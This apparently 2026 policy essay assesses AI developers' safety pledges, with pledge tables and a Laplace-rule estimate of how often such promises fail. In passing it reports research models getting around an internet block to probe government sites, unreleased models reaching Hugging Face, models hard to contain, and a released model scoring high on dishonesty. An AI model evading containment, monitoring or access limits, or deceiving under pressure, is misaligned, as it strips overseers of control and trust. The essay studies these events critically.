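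OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model, one of the new precautions, used about 20% as much computing power as running it. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and no one can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Astra was on sale by 11 September, no more than five weeks after OpenAI's first public warning. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

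OpenAI appears to have kept its commitment, though outsiders can't be sure. Under the April 2025 rules, the company was also supposed to halt development until it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. In August, some of Astra's training continued under stricter controls while much of the other work stayed paused. This complied with the rules if the controls met the required standard, but OpenAI both set that standard and judged whether the controls met it.

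OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after research models got around a block on internet access. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company did not announce the resumption until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

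During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, presumably a benefit to customers, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This delay fits the spirit of LeCun's forecast better than any other event of 2026, because the company found a fault and held the product back.

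The two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Even the best open-weight models lag by more than that, so the pauses would not have let the developers of those models catch up. OpenAI could have lost some ground to Anthropic or Google. Karnofsky's prediction was wrong if a few weeks count as significant, but it has held so far if he meant months.

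It is also unclear how much of the restraint came from the framework. The rules required OpenAI to slow Astra, but the September pause followed a security failure. Siddiqui describes employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers in the weeks before the pause, and OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Such pressure gives a company reasons to stop that it would lack if only its own staff knew about a problem.

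OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and OpenAI has said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, four months after it gave up its promise to pause alone. No joint pause is known to have followed.

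### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic has mostly held back by limiting who can use its models. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, its cybersecurity model, but gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix important software first. In June it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

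The arrangement continued in November, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model.

These limits probably cost Anthropic some sales, and they give defenders a head start. But they apply to a model Anthropic had already built, so they don't address harm it might cause inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged this in November, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

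### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

The spokesperson was responding to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

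The article is good evidence of a serious dispute but poor evidence of what most staff think. Mills's sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. The article doesn't give the number of employees who share the concern, and worried people are probably more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist.

But some leaders have said similar things under their own names. Beaumont reports that Altman warned in September that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. The same month, Anthropic's alignment lead posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei.

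OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". So Anthropic has shown some restraint since it dropped its pledge, but it now says only that it may hold back, whereas its 2023 policy required it to pause in certain circumstances.

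A developer can consistently believe that a model is unsafe to release and still keep it for research, including research on how to control it. That defence depends on keeping the model contained, but unreleased models reached Hugging Face. It also does little to justify training an even stronger model before anyone can control the present one, which some of Mills's sources objected to.

### What LeCun got right and wrong

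LeCun was right that developers can stop and sometimes do. OpenAI halted training when it chose to, spent heavily on safeguards and delayed a model that failed the company's own standard. The known incidents did limited damage, as he would have expected of a technology that engineers improve step by step.

His comparison with aircraft fails mainly because the timescales differ. By his own account, airliners took decades to become very safe, whereas Astra went on sale within five weeks of OpenAI's first warning about it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, sets the goal of making a structured, evidence-based argument that a training run is safe. It concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

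LeCun also assumed that developers would realise when a system was unsafe. OpenAI had largely built Astra before it found, through testing, that the model might be Critical. Anthropic still couldn't say how dangerous its models were in biology after months of study. Danger could be harder to recognise in more capable models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

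Even when some people realise that a system is unsafe, others may still build it. The "you" in LeCun's sentence covers employees who see the danger, executives who decide and competitors who may not stop. Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain its reasons and compare its safeguards with its competitors'. LeCun's forecast did not account for a developer that knows a system is dangerous and builds it because others will.

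| Claim | What it ruled out | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | Competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Untested |
| LeCun, June 2023 | Building a system after realising it is unsafe | Kept if only a company's formal verdict counts. Probably crossed by October 2026 if its leaders' warnings count |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Continuing without the required safeguards | Withdrawn in February 2026, after two years and five months |
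| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Developing a Critical model further without adequate safeguards | Narrowed in April 2025, after 16 months. The narrower version was apparently kept in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Continuing as normal when protections are late | Narrowed in February 2025, after almost nine months |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | Developing a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe Meta can't prevent | Untested, as far as outsiders can tell |

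The case for scoring LeCun's forecast as crossed depends on Altman's September warning. OpenAI resumed training three days after Beaumont reported the warning, but the company would answer that it had added safeguards in the meantime. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether those safeguards met Altman's standard.

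## Why some pledges gave way and others lasted

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, while OpenAI apparently kept a narrower promise that required a few weeks' delay. Across the pledges made since 2014, the sacrifice a promise required explains its outcome better than any other single factor. Developers have kept most of the promises that required little sacrifice and rewritten most of those that required a lot. But xAI broke an easy promise within a week, and Anthropic kept a demanding one.

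### How restraint fails

A developer can keep its pledge but interpret it narrowly, as Amazon did when it said its moratorium on "police use" had never covered the FBI. Gallagher describes a similar dispute at Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

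Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that newer model.

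A developer can also ignore its pledge, rewrite it to allow more, as OpenAI did with its ban on military use, or delete it before acting, as Google did with its weapons list. In the last two cases, the developer doesn't break the rules it has at the time.

Restraint can also fail when the developer hasn't changed its mind. Someone leaked the LLaMA weights that Meta had tried to restrict to researchers. Clearview AI, which had made no pledge, sold police the kind of face search that Google had withheld. A government can also demand that a developer drop its limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Developers give reason to doubt their word when they read a pledge narrowly, edit it quietly or plainly break it. A leak is evidence about a developer's security, and Clearview's sales are evidence about the market, but neither is a reason to doubt a developer's word.

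### The safeguards OpenAI said it did not need

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that includes the ability to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

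Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at this level needed safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI used it widely inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and one that is good at hacking might get around the company's monitoring. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, so it could not block a harmful action. OpenAI conceded in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document where it explains why its protections are sufficient.

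The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, a California law that since January 2026 has required large AI developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the disputed safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though it admitted that it had no robust test for it.

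The framework's wording gives OpenAI's reading limited support. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in a column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. A separate table gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it mentions a misalignment report under the heading of long-range autonomy. However, OpenAI also listed a lack of autonomy among the claims it could make to show that its safeguards were sufficient. That suggests the company was supposed to argue in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, rather than skip the report because it already believed this.

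OpenAI's belief was reasonable but unproven, because the evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI noted "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and American government testers saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and adapting multi-stage attacks.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

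OpenAI broke the plain wording of its pledge, although it disputes this. It could have avoided the dispute by amending one sentence before the release, but it clarified the pledge in the safety report for the model itself. Calvin and Johnston raised a similar question in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin asked in Fortune whether OpenAI would have safeguards for the higher "Critical" level in place before going further. Thirteen days later OpenAI announced it was slowing Astra, though nobody outside the company knows whether the criticism influenced that decision.

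### The limit xAI ignored

Elon Musk's company xAI set a numerical limit in its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025. A model could be released only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. The test records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then uses neutral questions on the same matter to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

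Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, which xAI released anyway. The company suggested that this was partly because its safety training taught the model to answer any request without clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it thought the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

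This answer does not mention the limit, which had no exception for programming models. It is also hard to reconcile with xAI's statement elsewhere in the same model card that it had run its usual tests because people could use the model as a general chatbot. Gallagher adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that takes actions than in one that only talks.

About a month after the release, The Information reported the breach, crediting AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". But xAI had published the score itself, and outsiders would probably never have learned of the breach otherwise. The episode therefore gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

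A company that ignores a limit six days after publishing it gives people little reason to rely on its other limits, even though this breach may have done little harm. One critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

Although xAI exceeded its limit within a week of setting it, the limit remained in the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, and later models complied. Gallagher gives a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, apparently mislabelling it an honesty rate. By April 2026 the rate had fallen to 27% on a modified version of the test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Ten months after setting the limit, xAI dropped it from its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June,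 and promised instead to proceed with a model only if it judged the risks acceptable.

### What it costs to keep a promise

A simple model explains many of these decisions. Let G be what a developer would gain by taking the step it promised not to take. Let T be the value of the trust and staff it would lose if people found out, F the legal penalty, and p the chance that they do find out. Breaking the pledge doesn't pay as long as

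p(T + F) > G

The developer's gain from taking the step it pledged not to take, G, usually grows as rivals take that step, because the developer starts losing customers to them. The developer can also rewrite the pledge openly and lose an amount of trust, R. The pledge therefore survives only while G is smaller than both R and the expected loss from breaking it, p(T + F).

Suppose Harrow Speech, the invented company that promised never to sell a tool for copying living people's voices, could sell it quietly to a few businesses, with a 60% chance that the public would find out. Discovery would cost Harrow $40 million in lost customers and staff, plus a $10 million fine. The expected cost of breaking the pledge is therefore 0.6 × (40 + 10), or $30 million.

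The tool would be worth $10 million to Harrow if no rival sold one, and $8 million more for each rival that did. The gain is $18 million with one rival, $26 million with two, and $34 million with three. If Harrow could only keep or break its pledge, it would break it when the third rival arrived. But if Harrow can also rewrite the pledge at a cost of $20 million, it will do that as soon as there are two rivals, and will never technically break it.

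Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost of a breach to $36 million, more than Harrow could gain even with three rivals. But the outcome would be the same, because rewriting the pledge would still cost only $20 million. Secrecy matters much more. With a 15% chance of discovery, the expected cost of a breach would be $7.5 million, and Harrow would break the pledge before any rival entered the market.

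California's law requires AI developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, so its scaling policy never became legally binding. The law also allows developers to change their frameworks, and Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like OpenAI, then worth $730 billion.

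### Promises that look worse later

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how a sincere plan can fail even if nobody's goals change and nobody is surprised. Suppose a government announces that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, to keep people from building houses there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them, and because people expect this, they build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because announcing it is the best choice at the start but carrying it out later is not.

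Anthropic's promise to pause had the same structure. In 2023 the promise demanded little of the company and brought it trust, recruits and a deadline for its safety work. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, argued that they reduced risk partly by creating urgency around protective measures. By 2026 Anthropic already had many of these benefits, but it had yet to carry out the pause, which might last years. The company could have made the promise sincerely in 2023 and still have wanted to drop it by 2026.

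In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained that people can make a promise credible by giving up the ability to break it without serious consequences. He pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because people will rely on a promise they can enforce in court. A developer could make a credible commitment by signing a contract with penalties, or by giving an outside body the power to stop a release. Anthropic did neither with its pledge to pause. It wrote the policy, judged when it applied and kept the right to revise it.

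In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They argued that because investors and suppliers of computing power pay for training and can withhold their support, even a company that cares about safety must behave like one that maximises profit or fall behind. They wanted campaigners to treat AI developers as ordinary corporations and focus less on their internal policies.

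Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its pause, largely for the reason Hermle and Leicht gave. They were less accurate about policies in general, since such policies led to both Anthropic's biological safeguards and OpenAI's slowdown on Astra. Their argument fits best where a promise threatens a developer's place among the leaders.

### The model and the record

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Were rivals bound? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Legal or contractual force | Outcome |
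|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police, 2020 | Low | A few, by their own pledges | Probably | None | Kept |
| Robot makers: no weapons on their general-purpose robots, 2022 | Low | Only the six signatories | Probably | None | Kept, as far as is known |
| xAI: 50% limit on dishonesty, 2025 | Low: retrain or delay one model | No | Only if xAI published the score | None at the time | Crossed |
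| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at the High level, tested in February 2026 | Moderate: better monitoring or a delay | Only by their own, different rules | Only if OpenAI described its safeguards | California law | Crossed on the plain wording, which OpenAI disputes |
| OpenAI: safeguards at the Critical level, tested in August 2026 | Moderate: weeks of slower development | Only by their own, different rules | Partly | California law | Apparently kept |
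| OpenAI: no military use, by March 2023 | High, as military demand grew | Few | Partly | None | Narrowed |
| Google: no weapons, 2018 | Low at first, high by 2025 | No | Partly | None | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are late, 2023 | Potentially very high: years of delay | No | Hardly, since Anthropic ran the tests | None | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use, 2025 | Very high by February 2026 | No | A concession, probably; misuse by the Pentagon, no | Contract | Kept |

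How much a developer had to give up to keep a pledge best predicts whether the pledge lasted. Developers kept two of the three pledges that required little sacrifice and one of the four that required a lot. Google's case is more informative than these counts, because its pledge stayed the same while the sacrifice grew. Google kept the pledge for years while military AI was a small market, and withdrew it once the market had grown and rivals were competing for it. This pattern warrants some caution, because anyone who rates the sacrifices after learning the outcomes will tend to find a good fit.

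The visibility of a pledge seems to affect how it fails more than whether it fails. The promises about weapons, military use and pausing were famous, and the companies changed them openly. The two breaches involved technical rules that few people read. The model predicts this, because a developer has less reason to edit a pledge if it expects nobody to notice a breach.

The other two columns do little to explain why some pledges lasted and others didn't. Almost none of the developers had rivals who were equally bound, so we can't tell from the record how much that would help. California's law was in force for both of OpenAI's cases, but the outcomes differed.

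The model does not explain xAI's behaviour very well. The company had little reputation for caution to lose, so it risked little by breaching the limit, but it could have avoided the breach at even less risk by adding one sentence exempting programming models. Most likely, nobody with authority over the release treated the limit as a rule, and a model based on costs and gains does not account for that kind of inattention.

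Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is harder for the model to explain. The model predicts that the company would give in, because it stood to lose its Pentagon contract and much of its other government business, and its rivals were ready to accept terms it rejected. The refusal may have earned Anthropic enough loyalty from staff and customers to cover the loss, but the model no longer predicts anything if a hidden gain in reputation can explain any act of restraint that loses a company business.

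Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, on 24 February 2026, and refused the Pentagon two days later. The same leaders gave up one costly pledge and kept another in the same week, so neither their character nor the company's finances can fully explain the difference. The purpose of each pledge may explain more. Anthropic's leaders thought that pausing alone would do little good if other developers continued. Refusing to take part in mass surveillance still has some point if another company takes the work, because the company that refused is not responsible for it.

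That explanation also has limits, because Google's weapons list was a refusal to take part too, and Google withdrew it. Leaders seem to differ in how much they mind doing something themselves, and outsiders can't measure this until a pledge is tested. The model could account for this by adding a term for leaders' own convictions, which would be large for Anthropic's two limits and unknown for most other pledges.

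### Telling a revision from an abandoned promise

Developers object, and are largely right, that changing a policy in response to new evidence is good judgement and that a company that never revised its rules would be dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update these policies as they understand the risks better. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic described "a public commitment" but also said that managing these risks should be "iterative". Readers who saw only a fixed promise had overlooked the statement that the approach should be iterative.

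Still, a right to revise does not justify every revision. A justified one should meet most of these conditions:

1. The developer has learned something about the danger that it could not reasonably have expected when it made the pledge.
2. It changes the pledge before a particular product or contract depends on the change.
3. It announces the change, gives its reasons and leaves the old text where people can compare the two.
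4. The new version protects people from the same harm about as well, or the developer shows that the harm is smaller than it had feared.
5. Someone who does not profit from the change has reviewed it.

Developers have accepted parts of this themselves. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it wanted its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say over the board, to have enough oversight to notice breaches, and that it wanted policy updates to go through "an appropriate process". OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only on certain conditions. OpenAI must confirm the release, find that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more cautious than the rival and share information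 that supports this claim.

The first condition rules out the most common excuse, which is competition. Competition is not new evidence if the developer could have foreseen it, and in 2023 anyone could have foreseen that Anthropic's rivals would keep going. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is useful only if the developer keeps it when its rivals continue.

OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 in full meets most of the conditions, because it followed a staged release and a review that OpenAI had announced at the start. Google's deletion of its weapons list meets far fewer, because its stated reasons concerned global competition rather than the harm that weapons do.

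Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy falls between them. The inconclusive biology tests were a good reason to revise tests and thresholds that depended on clear results, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. But it also abandoned the pause, and the new policy protects people less well from the harm that the pause addressed.

OpenAI's clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex was badly timed, because the release depended on it. xAI's timing was fine when it removed the 50% figure from its dishonesty limit, because its latest published score was well below that. xAI could also have reasonably argued that MASK was a poor measure of serious danger, but it did not make that argument in its new framework or offer a better number.

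If evidence is driving a developer's changes over several years, some of them should make its rules stricter. For example, Amazon extended its one-year pause on police use indefinitely, and OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training after its models escaped. When a developer's revisions all loosen its rules, and each comes just as a rule becomes expensive, new evidence is probably not the reason.

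## From the record to a probability

Developers have kept nine of 20 promises of restraint made since 2014 and have narrowed, withdrawn or broken the other eleven. The count covers the pledges and conditional commitments in the cases above, except two that remain untested. Applying a standard rule to that record gives a 55% chance that the next similar promise will fail. Defensible changes to the count can lower that estimate to 19% or raise it to 75%, so it is only a starting point for judging a new promise.

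### Every scored claim

The table's last column gives the number of years each claim lasted before it failed or, if it has been kept, has lasted so far. A claim counts as failed if it was narrowed, withdrawn or crossed.

| Claim | Kind | Date | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker: nobody would give an all-powerful AI control untested | Forecast | 2018 | Untested | |
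| Pinker: nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips | Forecast | January 2019 | Untested | |
| LeCun: nobody would give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards | Forecast | September 2019 | Untested, or kept if today's models count | |
| LeCun: developers won't build what they realise is unsafe | Forecast | June 2023 | Kept or crossed, depending on whose verdict counts | 3.3 if crossed |
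| DeepMind: no military or intelligence use | Pledge | January 2014 | Withdrawn or crossed by December 2025 | 11.9 at most |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Pledge | June 2018 | Withdrawn | 6.7 |
| Researchers at Google: no support for autonomous weapons | Pledge | July 2018 | Kept, though disputed | 8.4 so far |
| Google Cloud: no general-purpose face recognition | Pledge | December 2018 | Kept | 8.0 so far |
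| IBM's letter: no general-purpose face recognition | Pledge | June 2020 | Kept | 6.5 so far |
| IBM's comment to The Verge: no development of face recognition | Pledge | June 2020 | Probably crossed | 3.1 |
| Amazon: no police use of face recognition | Pledge | June 2020 | Narrowed by January 2024 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police departments | Pledge | June 2020 | Kept | 6.5 so far |
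| Meta: only narrow uses of face recognition | Pledge | November 2021 | Kept | 5.1 so far |
| Robot makers: no weapons on general-purpose robots | Pledge | October 2022 | Kept | 4.2 so far |
| OpenAI: no military use | Pledge | By March 2023 | Narrowed | 0.8 at least |
| Meta: no military use of Llama 2 | Pledge | July 2023 | Narrowed | 1.3 |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Pledge | July 2025 | Kept | 1.4 so far |
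| OpenAI: three military red lines | Pledge | February 2026 | Kept | 0.8 so far |
| OpenAI: assist a rival close to AGI | Conditional | April 2018 | Untested | |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are late | Conditional | September 2023 | Withdrawn | 2.4 |
| OpenAI: no further development at the Critical level | Conditional | December 2023 | Narrowed | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind: pause or take extra care if protections are late | Conditional | May 2024 | Narrowed | 0.7 |
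| Meta: stop if a model would uniquely enable catastrophe | Conditional | February 2025 | Untested | |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at the High level | Conditional | April 2025 | Crossed, though disputed | 0.8 |
| OpenAI: safeguards at the Critical level | Conditional | April 2025 | Apparently kept | 1.6 so far |
| xAI: no release above 50% dishonesty | Conditional | August 2025 | Crossed | 0.02 |

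This record leaves out three statements because they may not have been pledges: OpenAI's refusal in February 2019 to publish GPT-2, and the limits on live internet access that Anthropic and OpenAI each announced in late 2026. Including them would add one failure and two kept pledges, and move the estimates below by about three percentage points.

The four outside forecasts are almost no help in estimating a probability, because three are untested and the other has no agreed outcome. The forecasts that people most often cite as failures, such as the one that AI would be kept offline, have no named speaker, so they aren't in the record.

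Developers kept eight of the 14 pledges and narrowed three. DeepMind's condition was withdrawn or broken, Google withdrew its weapons list, and IBM probably broke its second commitment. Of the eight conditional commitments, developers kept only one, narrowed two, withdrew one and broke two. The other two are untested.

### Counting failures

Suppose developers made ten similar pledges and six failed. The obvious estimate for the eleventh is a 60% chance of failure, but the same reasoning after a single broken pledge would make the next failure certain. A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids this. If k of n pledges have failed, the chance that the next one fails is

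(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Six failures in ten pledges give a probability of 7/12, or 58%. The rule assumes that every pledge of this kind has the same unknown chance of failing, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before we see any evidence. For a given p, the probability of k failures and n − k successes in a particular order is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Averaging p with these probabilities as weights gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record.

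The imaginary cases have little effect on an estimate from 20 promises but largely determine an estimate from one. LeCun's 2023 remark is the only forecast with a possible result. One case is too few for an estimate, because the chance of failure would be 33% or 67% depending on how one scores the remark.

Laplace's rule also doesn't account for how long each commitment has lasted. Google Cloud's eight-year-old pledge and OpenAI's nine-month-old red lines each count as one success, although OpenAI has had far less time to break its commitment.

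### Counting time

The alternative is to assume that a pledge has the same risk of failing in every year it is in force. The yearly failure rate, r, is then the number of failures divided by the pledge-years, the total time that all the pledges were in force. If the ten pledges in the example lasted 60 years in total, their six failures give a rate of 0.1 a year. The share that survives t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so at that rate 61% survive five years.

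A pledge still in force adds its years so far to the total number of pledge-years, T, but adds nothing to the number of failures, k. Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to American police departments, for example, adds 6.5 pledge-years. Nobody knows how long it will last, but at a yearly failure rate of r, it had a chance of e^(−6.5r) of lasting this long. Each failed pledge contributes a similar term, multiplied by r because it failed at the end. Multiplying the terms for all the pledges gives r^k × e^(−rT), which is largest when r = k/T.

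Leaving out the surviving promises would badly distort the estimate. The eleven failed promises lasted 32.6 years in total, which gives a failure rate of 0.34 a year and implies that only 19% of promises would survive five years.

### What the record gives

The 20 promises add up to 75.1 pledge-years, and 11 of the promises failed. That is about 0.15 failures per pledge-year, a rate at which 48% of promises would survive five years. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next promise fails at 12/22, or 55%. With only 20 cases, any true chance of failure between about a third and three-quarters would fit the record fairly well.

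| How to count | Chance that the next promise fails | Share that survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 promises, with "narrowed" as failed | 55% | 48% |
| The 14 pledges only | 44% | 64% |
| The six conditional commitments only | 75% | 3% |
| All 20, with "narrowed" as kept | 32% | 67% |
| All 20, with each kept promise counted twice | 39% | 63% |
| "Narrowed" as kept, and each kept promise counted twice | 19% | 79% |
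| All 20, with each developer given equal weight | 52% | 48% |

The 3% for conditional commitments is based on less than seven pledge-years, which is too little data to take the figure literally. All six commitments date from 2023 or later and concern the most competitive part of the industry. Pledges from that period also failed faster than older ones, so the commitments' age and timing probably explain part of the difference.

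How to count "narrowed" cases depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who relied on OpenAI's 2023 ban on military use lost that protection when OpenAI rewrote the rule, and should count it as a failure. Someone who wants to know how often developers break rules still in force should count it as kept, but stop counting time on the day of the edit, because the old rule could not be broken after that.

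The wording of the pledges matters just as much. If Google Cloud, IBM and Meta had promised what many newspaper readers probably thought they had promised about face recognition, there would be 14 failures in 20, and Laplace's rule would put the probability of failure at 68%.

Counting each kept promise twice is a rough correction for the attention that broken ones attract. It assumes that a kept promise is half as likely as a broken one to become well known enough to be included in the table. Newspapers favour broken political promises by a similar ratio, but nobody has measured the ratio for AI developers. The correction might be unnecessary for some kinds of promise, because a breach of an obscure technical rule is easy to miss.

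The 20 cases are not independent, since OpenAI and Google account for five each. Giving each developer equal weight barely changes the estimates, but removing either company changes them more. The share of pledges that survives five years falls from 48% to 36% without Google's long-lived pledges and rises to 56% without OpenAI's.

Shared pressures are harder to correct for. Four pledges failed as military demand grew, and three conditional commitments gave way to worries about competitors. If each group counts as one event, there are six failures and nine successes, and Laplace's rule gives a 41% chance of failure. But the kept pledges share causes too. Counting the four on face recognition as one event and the four on weapons as another leaves six failures and three successes, which raises the chance to 64%. Dependence between cases can therefore move the estimate either way, and it means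 that the 20 promises provide less information than 20 independent cases would.

The assumption of a constant yearly rate fits the record worst. All eleven known failures fall between June 2023 and February 2026, assuming DeepMind's condition failed near the end of its possible date range. There were no failures in the roughly 38 pledge-years before June 2023. At a constant rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of that would be less than 1%, although choosing the dividing date after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast. Since June 2023 the rate has been about 0.3 a year. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of promises would survive five years.

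No failure in the table dates from after February 2026. The pressure may have eased, or developers may now write promises they can keep, but only nine months have passed, and a breach may take longer than that to come to light. For a new promise by a leading developer, the rate since 2023 is probably a better guide than the average since 2014, because the industry was much smaller for most of the time the older pledges were in force.

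### Audits that chose their sample in advance

Selection bias is smaller if researchers decide whom and what to score before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues did this with the 2023 White House commitments, and the 16 signatories averaged 53% on the researchers' rubric.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. They also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%, with eight scoring zero. Security concerns can't explain the lack of disclosure there, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws needs people to know about the rewards. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

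The 53% average measures something different from the 45% of promises that developers kept in the table above. The White House commitments mostly required companies to take actions such as testing models and publishing the results, and the researchers gave a mark for public evidence of each action. A company could score 100% on this rubric while selling to armies, and one that kept a promise not to sell to them may have nothing to publish.

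The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against that step. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score for restraint would have to withhold credit in such cases, because a single contrary act breaks a promise.

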